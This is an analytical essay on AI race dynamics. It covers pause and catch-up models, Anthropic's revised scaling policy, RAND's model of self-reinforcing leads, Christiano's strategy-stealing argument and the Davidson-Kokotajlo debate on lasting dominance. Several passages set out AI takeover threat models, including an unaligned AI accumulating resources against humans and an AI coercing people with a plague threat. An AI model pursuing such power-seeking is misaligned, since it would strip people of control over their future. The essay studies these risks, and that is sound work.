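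A threshold below 1% is probably too generous. It implies that the rival's research goes only as fast as it would with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, and China probably has more than that. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, which puts China at about 6% of the American total. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a projection that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach 4% of the computing capacity of its American competitor Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers also use smuggled chips and foreign data centres. If the rival has 4% to 6% of the leader's computing power, Gan's square-root rule puts the rival's own research at 20% to 25% of the leader's speed, and the leader would have to keep 2% to 3% of its computing power in research.

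Growing computing power matters even if both sides stop. In Plan A, another of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, stop improving their best models in 2035 and restart in 2040. During such a pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing computers. If one of them secretly resumes research, the later it starts, the faster it will progress.

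Gan calculates how long a rival six months behind would take to catch up, depending on when it broke the agreement. The diffusion rate is lower for rivals that do more of their own research, and zero for the rival in the last row.

| Rival's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (main case) | 12 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months |
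| 27% | 9.1 months | 5.91 months | 3.55 months |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 4.61 months | 2.60 months |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months |

The catch-up time in the last row is shorter than the rival's six-month lag because the leader made the same progress with fewer computers. If China has 4% to 6% of American computing power, it falls between the first two rows.

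An inspection system that is fast enough at the start of a pause may be too slow later. In the main case, if it took ten months to discover a secret programme, the leader could restart in time during the first weeks of the pause. After a year, the leader would find out more than a month too late.

Faster detection costs more, so Gan also calculates how long the agreement would be worthwhile for both countries. With the payoffs Gan chose, it is worthwhile until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also promise to do equal amounts of safety research, and can check that they do, the agreement remains worthwhile until month 25.5.

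The result is sensitive to the payoffs, which are invented. They are based on a race less dangerous than the one in the rest of Gan's model, which ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the countries believed that figure, the leader would at first rather let a cheating rival go ahead than restart the race. Its threat to restart would not deter cheating until about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous. In that case, the agreement would be worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

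A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. Suppose the leader waits out a full 36-month pause while its rival cheats from the first day. The rival passes the leader after a year, but once in front it can no longer copy the leader, and its own research is slow. In Gan's main case, the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

### Spending the lead early, late or evenly

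A careful leader can also choose when to slow down. If it is willing to give up six months of progress over two years, it could stop for the first six months, work at 75% of normal speed throughout, or stop for the last six months. The table applies Gan's constant-speed formulas to each choice, again using the six-month example.

| When the leader gives up six months of progress | Lowest catch-up time | Catch-up time after two years |
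|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.0 months | 11.6 months |
| Evenly | 9.9 months | 9.9 months |
| At the end | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

All three leaders end up equally capable. The one that stops early has the largest lead after two years because its rival has had less to copy for most of that time. The one that spreads its delay over every generation never has a dangerously small lead. The one that stops late is most at risk of being overtaken when its models are strongest.

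The AI Futures Project nevertheless argues for slowing down late. It expects the risk from going too fast to be higher then, and stronger AI could do more of the alignment work, so each extra month would be worth more. It proposes several rules, which differ in when they cause delay:

- A temporary pause would stop all work on stronger models while better rules were being prepared.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, would leave little for capability research. Most of the delay would come early.
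- A rule that only models trained at least nine months earlier may do AI research would cause more delay as progress sped up.
- A limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month, would let a company move quickly when it could show that this was safe and make it slow down when it couldn't.

The group considers the risk limit the best of these if outside assessors can apply it well. In an example based on its own judgment, the group gives a full-speed takeoff a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and the limit reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

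Gan simulates similar rules with a rival that keeps racing. In one of the last two columns, the country that finishes first makes the other country's AI harmless, for instance by using its own AI for defence. In the other column, the danger lasts until both countries have finished.

| Leader's policy | Lowest catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the winner ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
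|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause at the start, used for safety research | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research and 25% for safety throughout | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |

If the winner ends the danger, the two rules that slow the leader late in the race do worse than racing. If both countries finish, the risk limit does no better than racing, and the rule about older models does only slightly better. Without a rival, the risk limit would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival, it delays the leader at the most dangerous stage, which lets the rival almost catch up. The rival then has very capable AI too, and in Gan's model the rival learns about safety only half as fast.

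This is a serious problem for a careful leader that plans to save its lead for the end. But Gan's calibration assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, whereas one of the AI Futures Project's main reasons for waiting is that stronger AI would make the research more productive. The AI Futures Project accepts, though, that spending the time at lower capability may be better if rivals can easily steal or imitate the leader's models.

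The best time to pause also depends on how fast AI develops. When Gan doubles the length of the full-speed takeoff to 36 months, the best unilateral pause starts after almost 15 months instead of immediately, and leaves a 49% chance of catastrophe.

It is also uncertain how much safer a developer can make its models by using its lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a developer can keep its monthly risk near 1% without reaching any level of capability more than 12 months late. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If every computer were used for safety research, this would take about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and development can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes,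 the developer cannot meet both limits, however it uses its lead.

Starting safety research early has an advantage if the early research is productive enough. In one plan, a developer first puts all its computing power into safety. Because it starts capability research late, it needs a smaller share of its computing power for that work and can keep using the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, excluding the risk from the rival's own AI, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the developer instead waits to focus on safety, its research may be more productive, but a late pause can't undo a risk it has already taken.

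### Would a developer with a small lead slow down?

Firstpost reports that Anthropic's earlier framework required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded its safety controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that requirement. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

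*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out the company's reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

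The earlier promise was weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, points out that the company had always been free to revise the policy. The earlier policy also included the possibility that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

In Gan's model, a leader with a bigger lead can halt for longer, which gives some support to a condition based on the size of the lead. But the lead in months is the wrong measure, because the time a rival needs to catch up also depends on how it makes progress. A six-month lead allows a 12-month halt against a rival that mostly copies, but only a 4.4-month halt against one that has equal computing power and does its own research.

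Anthropic's closest competitors are roughly its equals, because they have similar access to chips and are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind. By Gan's formula, if Anthropic had a three-month lead over an equal rival that copies nothing, it could halt for about 2.6 months before being overtaken. The postponement it announced in November, of at least six weeks, would fit within that limit if it doesn't overrun by much. A lasting slowdown would be harder to sustain. If Anthropic kept working 10% more slowly than the same rival, and both speeds stayed constant, the rival would overtake it after two and a half years.

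Such a condition also makes developers least likely to pause when competition is closest. If every company adopted it, none would have to pause in a close race, even if all of them thought a pause was necessary.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) is an attempt to solve this problem. As Gan summarises it, slowing capability growth could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

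In Gan's calibration, the United States could get most of that time without China's cooperation, but only by slowing down rather than stopping. It could stop for at most 12 months, which would delay the end of the takeoff by only about five months because the computers installed during the halt would speed up the research afterwards.

If the leading country used 5% of its computing power for research throughout, it would add about 15 months to the 18-month takeoff, and the catch-up time would never fall below 4.5 months. To add two years, it would have to cut the share to about 1.6%, and the catch-up time would then fall below three months at some point. These figures again assume a rival whose own research is very slow. A faster rival would leave less time, so the second year probably depends on an agreement.

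### Does falling behind make developers less careful?

Gan assumes that the rival races at full speed whatever the leader does. A real rival might react to its position in the race, and so might a careful developer that is losing its lead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

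In the experiment, players recruited online were matched in pairs, and each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

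Only the winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players in 172 pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe in about 56% of rounds in both the 60% and 90% groups, compared with 64% in a 10% group that the researchers added later.

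Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to each other. In the two most detailed analyses, a player in an average position who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind made players less careful is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The effect was smaller and not significant when the same analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses that didn't let the effect depend on the last round's choices, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but this wasn't significant either.

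The design may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose risked little by choosing Unsafe. In a real AI race, an accident at a developer in second place could harm that developer and everyone else.

The players were also individuals competing for a few pounds, not companies with boards, customers and regulators. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition reduced their caution. Each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so the patterns don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

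If AI developers do match each other as the players did, a careful leader's behaviour would influence how much risk its rival takes, but the rival would have to see that behaviour. The players saw every choice their opponent made, whereas AI companies do much of their safety work, and take many of their risks, where their rivals can't see.

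## When does a gap become permanent?

A developer that loses the lead may regain it. Since 2024, leading AI companies have repeatedly fallen behind and come back within months. An overtaken developer stays behind permanently only if something about being behind prevents it from catching up. People who call a gap unbridgeable don't all mean the same thing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the danger as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Such a gap is permanent because the leader can stop everyone else from closing it. This doesn't become possible at any particular capability ratio, because it depends on what the leader can do to others and how well they can defend themselves.

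A gap can also matter when no developer dominates. The careful developer's share of combined capability fell to about 6% in fourteen years, even though nobody had attacked it. It could still recover if its rival's capability stopped growing.

RAND proposes a third meaning, a "decisive economic advantage", which is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. RAND distinguishes this from domination because a leader may be able to coerce others without wanting to. It also accepts that the advantage can end if conditions change.

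### When a lead makes itself bigger

RAND models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z), and the hardware they have to run it on (h). Each gap is a natural logarithm, so zero means the two economies are level on that measure.

dx/dt = φ + λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h, if positive)

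dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

The constants φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a while. Each λ describes how a gap changes by itself. If λx is −0.14 a year, for example, copying and the follower's own efforts halve the technology gap in about five years.

The other terms connect the gaps. Developers learn how to improve their AI when it is widely used (β), and better AI gets used more widely (ρ). The income gap y, which is x + z when investment responds quickly, lets the leader buy more hardware (μ). A hardware shortage limits the use of AI (τ), and learning then depends on h instead of z.

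Suppose there is plenty of hardware and the head start is over. All the gaps then shrink to zero if λx + λz is negative and

λx × λz > β × ρ

If λx is −0.3 and λz is −0.2, a technology gap of x can sustain a deployment gap of ρ × x / 0.2, the size at which the deployment gap shrinks as fast as better technology rebuilds it. That deployment gap adds β × ρ × x / 0.2 to the technology gap each year, while copying removes 0.3 × x. The lead therefore fades only if β × ρ is below 0.06.

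RAND's appendix confirms this condition for the full system. Hardware doesn't enter the condition, because hardware that nobody is short of can't affect the other two gaps. Slow investment doesn't change the condition either, but only delays the effect on income.

A lead can therefore keep growing even when copying works and each gap would close if left alone. RAND represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that a bigger technology gap speeds up its own growth. The condition then fails whatever the values of β and ρ.

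When hardware is scarce, a slower loop takes over. The leader spends income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn from it, and the better AI raises income again. The lead then grows if β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ).

Scarce hardware often helps the follower. In an example that RAND calls a "stable gap", β × ρ (0.08) exceeds λx × λz (0.0225), so the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful. When hardware is scarce, the gap is stable because the damping side of the second condition (0.015) exceeds the feedback side (0.010). But a leader that reinvests enough of its income can turn scarcity into a barrier against everyone else.

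### Where an alignment cost fits in

RAND doesn't model alignment costs. If we treat the rival as the leader and the careful developer as the follower, a permanent slowdown fits most naturally in the constant φ. Like the term s × g in the diffusion equation, φ widens the technology gap by the same amount each year, whatever its size.

If the condition for stability holds, the technology gap settles at

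x = φ × λz / (β × ρ − λx × λz)

This table uses invented numbers. The careful developer is 10% slower than a rival whose capability grows about 2.7-fold a year, so φ is 0.1. Again, λx is −0.3 and λz is −0.2, β and ρ are equal, and hardware is plentiful.

| β and ρ | Capability ratio after 10 years | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 1.55 | 2.7 |
| 0.23 | 1.63 | 17 |
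| 0.25 | 1.70 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | no limit |

Doubling the alignment cost would square every ratio in the table, but the limit would still disappear at the same feedback strength. The cost affects the size of a stable gap, but feedback and copying determine whether the gap is stable.

Being just above or just below the boundary also makes little difference over ten years. With feedback of 0.23 the gap eventually stops growing, and with 0.25 it never does, yet after ten years the ratios are 1.63 and 1.70. Nobody could tell from the size of the gap which case they were in, and a developer would have little reason to care. With feedback of 0.5, the lack of a limit matters within a decade.

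Once the gap is unstable, lowering the alignment cost only delays the gap's growth. In the last row, cutting the cost to a tenth would delay the gap reaching any given large size by about nine years. That could be enough if the dangerous period is short.

Some alignment costs can't be modeled as a constant. A careful developer that restricts what its models do may learn less from each use. Its disadvantage then grows as AI use expands, so the gap can keep growing even if the stability condition holds. In Burtsev's model, throwing away AI-written research that nobody could verify caused a similar problem.

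### How often the simulated gaps exploded

Nobody knows the real values of β, ρ or most of the other parameters, so RAND drew them at random from wide ranges. It ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and either fast or slow investment.

In 21% of the simulations, the economies were on course to converge. In 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that point, if the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's income. The remaining 28% counted as diverging, but so slowly that the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

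A longer head start made the gaps bigger but didn't make convergence less common. With fast investment, the share of simulations that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% with a 3-month head start to 62% with a 24-month one. The share that converged stayed between 20% and 24% in every group. This is consistent with treating an alignment cost as a constant, although a recurring cost doesn't fade as a head start does.

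The overall shares reflect the ranges RAND chose more than they reflect the world. RAND drew λx from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations, and in those the lead had to grow whatever the other values were. Those simulations produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 simulations with a negative λx, only 82 reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware loop caused 80 of these, and learning from use without a hardware shortage caused the other two.

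The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess based on other guesses. RAND starts from a Forethought estimate that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. It then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up.

At the other end, with RAND's lowest λx, about 2.5% of the gap closes each month. RAND's range comes partly from studies of how quickly knowledge from ordinary research becomes obsolete. Gan assumed 10.6% a month for a country copying the leader in AI. If Gan's figure is closer to the truth, the gap would stay stable until β and ρ were each twice as strong as in the table.

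RAND also tested policies the follower could use while the gap was growing toward a hundredfold. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows the leader's research. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits where the leader can sell its AI. Each policy starts when the leader's income reaches five times the follower's and lasts until year 20.

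| Policy | Hundredfold gap avoided, λx positive | Hundredfold gap avoided, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion because the medium version lowers λx by only 0.04, which is rarely enough to make it negative. Strong denial that starts early enough prevents about a quarter of these gaps, but it delays most of the others by only a year or so. Without an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap takes longer to develop, so the follower has more time to notice it.

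RAND concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion is most convincing for an intelligence explosion. In the slower cases, strong denial worked about as well when the follower waited somewhat longer, so force could make up for some delay. These are policies for governments, since a careful company can't cut off its rival's chips.

All of this assumes that alignment succeeds. In RAND's model, AI does what its operators intend and stays under human control, so a leader loses nothing by moving too fast. The model therefore leaves out the main reason to accept an alignment cost, and also the time a careless rival might lose to accidents.

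### Can a careful majority keep its share?

If most developers were careful, they might not need to be faster than the careless ones. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considers a world where humans control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI controls 1%, and asks whether humans could expect to keep 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

Jessica Taylor has argued that humans who start with 99% of resources could keep 99% of influence against an unaligned AI that starts with the other 1%. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry they should all end up with the same amount, which leaves the AI with 1%.

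The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent one that gains them about as much influence. That influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want to do with it. Investing is easy to match, since an aligned AI can make the same investments and put the profits in a different account.

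A recurring alignment cost breaks the symmetry. Suppose the 99 careful groups take 10% longer over every generation, and resources quadruple every six months in the unaligned AI's hands. With no copying and nobody stepping in, the AI's share would grow from 1% to half in about 18 years. If the groups took only 1% longer, it would need about 167 years. (These figures apply the earlier constant-growth formula to Christiano's example.)

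Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If people can build smart AI but not aligned AI, the best strategy available to an unaligned AI is one they can't use. Other failures would remain even if alignment were solved:

- An AI that doesn't need clean air or food could threaten people with a plague, and they would have no equivalent threat to make.
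- A group that doesn't care whether the world survives can take profitable risks that a cautious group would refuse.
- People spend resources on things other than future influence. If they spent only a tenth of theirs on it while the AI spent everything, the AI would end up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

Christiano calls the last of these a one-time advantage because it changes the shares only once. That is true if each side's resources grow equally fast afterwards. If people also invest less in growth every year, the advantage compounds.

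The rival that skips safety checks resembles the group that takes reckless risks. Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because someone trying to kill everyone seemed more likely to cause extinction than an accident was. But he was comparing causes of extinction, and a careless AI developer could gain a large share of the world's resources long before it had a serious accident.

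A game from a later online debate illustrates how a cautious developer can lose without any accident. Two developers race, and at most one can win. Each in turn may gamble, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If neither gambles, each wins half the time. The reckless developer values winning at 3 and anything else at zero. The careful one values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and ruin at zero.

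The careful developer moves first. Gambling has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because its rival will then gamble. Giving up at once is worth 2, so the careful developer gives up. It can't copy its rival's willingness to gamble, because it would mind ruin more. Defenders of strategy-stealing reply that, once alignment is fully solved, the competition for long-run resources is much closer to zero-sum, which this game is not.

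### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that strategy-stealing was a goal rather than an assumption. Dai added that if it proved false or too difficult to achieve, people would do better to seek a large lead of their own or persuade governments to prevent unaligned AI. Christiano replied that it was something to assume for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

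Wei Dai's more serious objection is that an AI that stays under its user's control may be unable to compete with an unaligned one. It follows the user's wishes, even mistaken ones, and may avoid plans the user can't understand. An unaligned AI has no such limits, so people might fail to match its best strategies even if their own AI was intelligent enough to think of them.

Christiano answered that the user could ask the AI to gain influence and keep it under the user's control, not just make narrow requests such as starting a car company. The AI would judge which resources were useful by drawing on everything an unaligned AI knew about them. It could find moves as good as the unaligned AI's by the same kind of search, so it wouldn't need to watch that AI and copy it.

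Wei Dai still objected that an unaligned AI searches for ways to reach one fixed goal, whereas an aligned AI has no fixed long-term goal to search with. Christiano conceded that the strategy-stealing assumption has to cover this difference, since it requires that good plans for a specific goal can be turned into good plans for gaining flexible influence. At worst, he thought, an aligned AI could look for strategies that would be useful for many different goals.

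So the reply identifies what alignment research would have to achieve, but doesn't show that the research can achieve it. If an aligned AI has to stop and explain its plans to someone who thinks at human speed, the disadvantage recurs with every plan.

Christiano points out that even if strategy-stealing fails, a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, or tax those who save everything for future influence. A majority with 99% of the world's resources would have eighteen years to do this. The argument is much less reassuring if the careful side starts with half of the resources or less, and one reader of Christiano's essay doubted that people who had failed to solve alignment would ever hold 99%.

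### Could one country outgrow all the others?

A country with most of the world's output could also pull away without taking anything from anyone. Tom Davidson makes the case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI can do all kinds of work, output can pay for more AI workers, who produce more output. Growth then speeds up, and the biggest economy pulls further ahead because it is further along the same path. (Davidson calls the argument speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.)

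Trade raises the share of world output needed for a permanent lead. The United States produces about a quarter, but the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or group of countries therefore needs more than half. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share if it leads in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

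In Davidson's equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A careful group of countries with 55% of world output could therefore lose up to 18% of its growth rate to alignment and still grow faster than the rest of the world. With 70% of output it could lose up to 57%, but with 51% only about 4%. This calculation extends Davidson's argument and assumes that the two sides neither trade nor learn from each other.

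A bare majority would also take a long time to become decisive. If the bigger side started with 51% and bore no alignment cost, it would have to grow about 220-fold to become ten times the size of the smaller side, which would have grown 23-fold in the same time. If growth slowed before then, the majority would matter much less.

Davidson considers several objections. One is that no country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader could avoid most of this loss by withdrawing from trade gradually. Another is that members of a winning group might fear that some of them would later do the same to the others. But a shared ideology could hold the group together, and a single country's government could prevent a split.

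The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, because AI is worth most where there are also workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. To stop this knowledge from spreading, the US government would have to block sales that made the country richer.

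Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. A group of allies might make that effort against authoritarian countries, extending today's limits on chip exports. Space could later make a lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But space would mainly preserve the dominance of a country already ahead, unless the first to arrive can take nearly everything.

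### Is six months enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo disagrees that a leader would need a large effort to stop others from copying it. In a LessWrong exchange under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argues that knowledge spreads only as fast as people can change jobs, spy and take products apart. If a leader progresses at 100 times the normal speed, a product will be obsolete by the time a follower has spent months copying it. Leaks would also become rarer as AI replaced the people who know the secrets.

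Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier has extra clues. But he was imagining a follower with AI almost as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining one with ordinary human engineers or much weaker AI. They agreed that a follower with nearly equal AI could copy almost 100 times as fast as today.

A six-month lag may leave the follower with much weaker AI. Kokotajlo used *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, as a rough guide. When the leader's research in that scenario runs at 100 times normal speed, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson estimated that six months would then mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, perhaps like having a thousand times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter.

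A millionfold gain in six months is a doubling about every nine days. At that rate, a two-week safety check would put a careful developer behind by a factor of almost 3, and a six-week delay by a factor of about 24. Whether either gap is decisive depends on what the rival can do with its lead in those weeks.

Building chip factories and data centres still takes longer than that. RAND uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Superhuman AI would presumably shorten these times, but the rival would have to start with existing factories and machines. Hacking, persuasion and trading need much less construction, so the rival could probably use a short lead in those areas first.

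Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead could be turned into lasting dominance. The leader would sell software, films and drugs, and use the income to buy raw materials and labour. With these it would build robots that build more robots. Once it owned more than half of the world's useful physical capital, it could stop trading and outgrow everyone else. Kokotajlo thinks even a small country or a single company might do this.

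The less capital the leader starts with, the faster its robots would have to multiply. If everyone else's capital stayed the same, a country with a quarter of the world's capital would have to double its own every 3.8 months to reach half of the total within six months. A country with 5% would have to double it every six weeks, and a company with 0.1% every 18 days. Davidson doubts that doubling times would fall below three months so soon after AI research took off. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superhuman AI could design and build something like self-copying nanotechnology in less than three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson accepts that it is above 5%.

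If software progress stalls before robots have multiplied, then six months later the follower has AI about as good as the leader's. It may then have years to catch up in factories and robots. Kokotajlo expects the software and robot stages to overlap, which would leave the follower much less time.

Other countries could also attack the leader or refuse to trade with it, though Kokotajlo's prediction explicitly assumes that they do neither. A few suppliers might be able to hold the leader back without any government's help. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories can't easily do without. Davidson suggests that ASML could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replies that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides.

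Other countries could tax whatever the leader's companies produce there and use the money to buy AI. But a leader that wanted to stay ahead would keep its best AI and sell only the second best. Kokotajlo compares the leader's factories abroad to those that European colonisers built in Africa and India, often through peaceful trade, without the local people becoming the colonisers' equals.

Whether a gap becomes permanent depends largely on whether the leader is a single company. If several American companies have equally good AI, they will compete to sell it, and a German firm could rent the best AI available and use it to copy American products. A company with a monopoly could refuse to sell its AI for that purpose. A careful developer six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals might therefore be able to catch up by renting their AI, but if it were that far behind a single rival, it would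 depend on what that rival was willing to sell.
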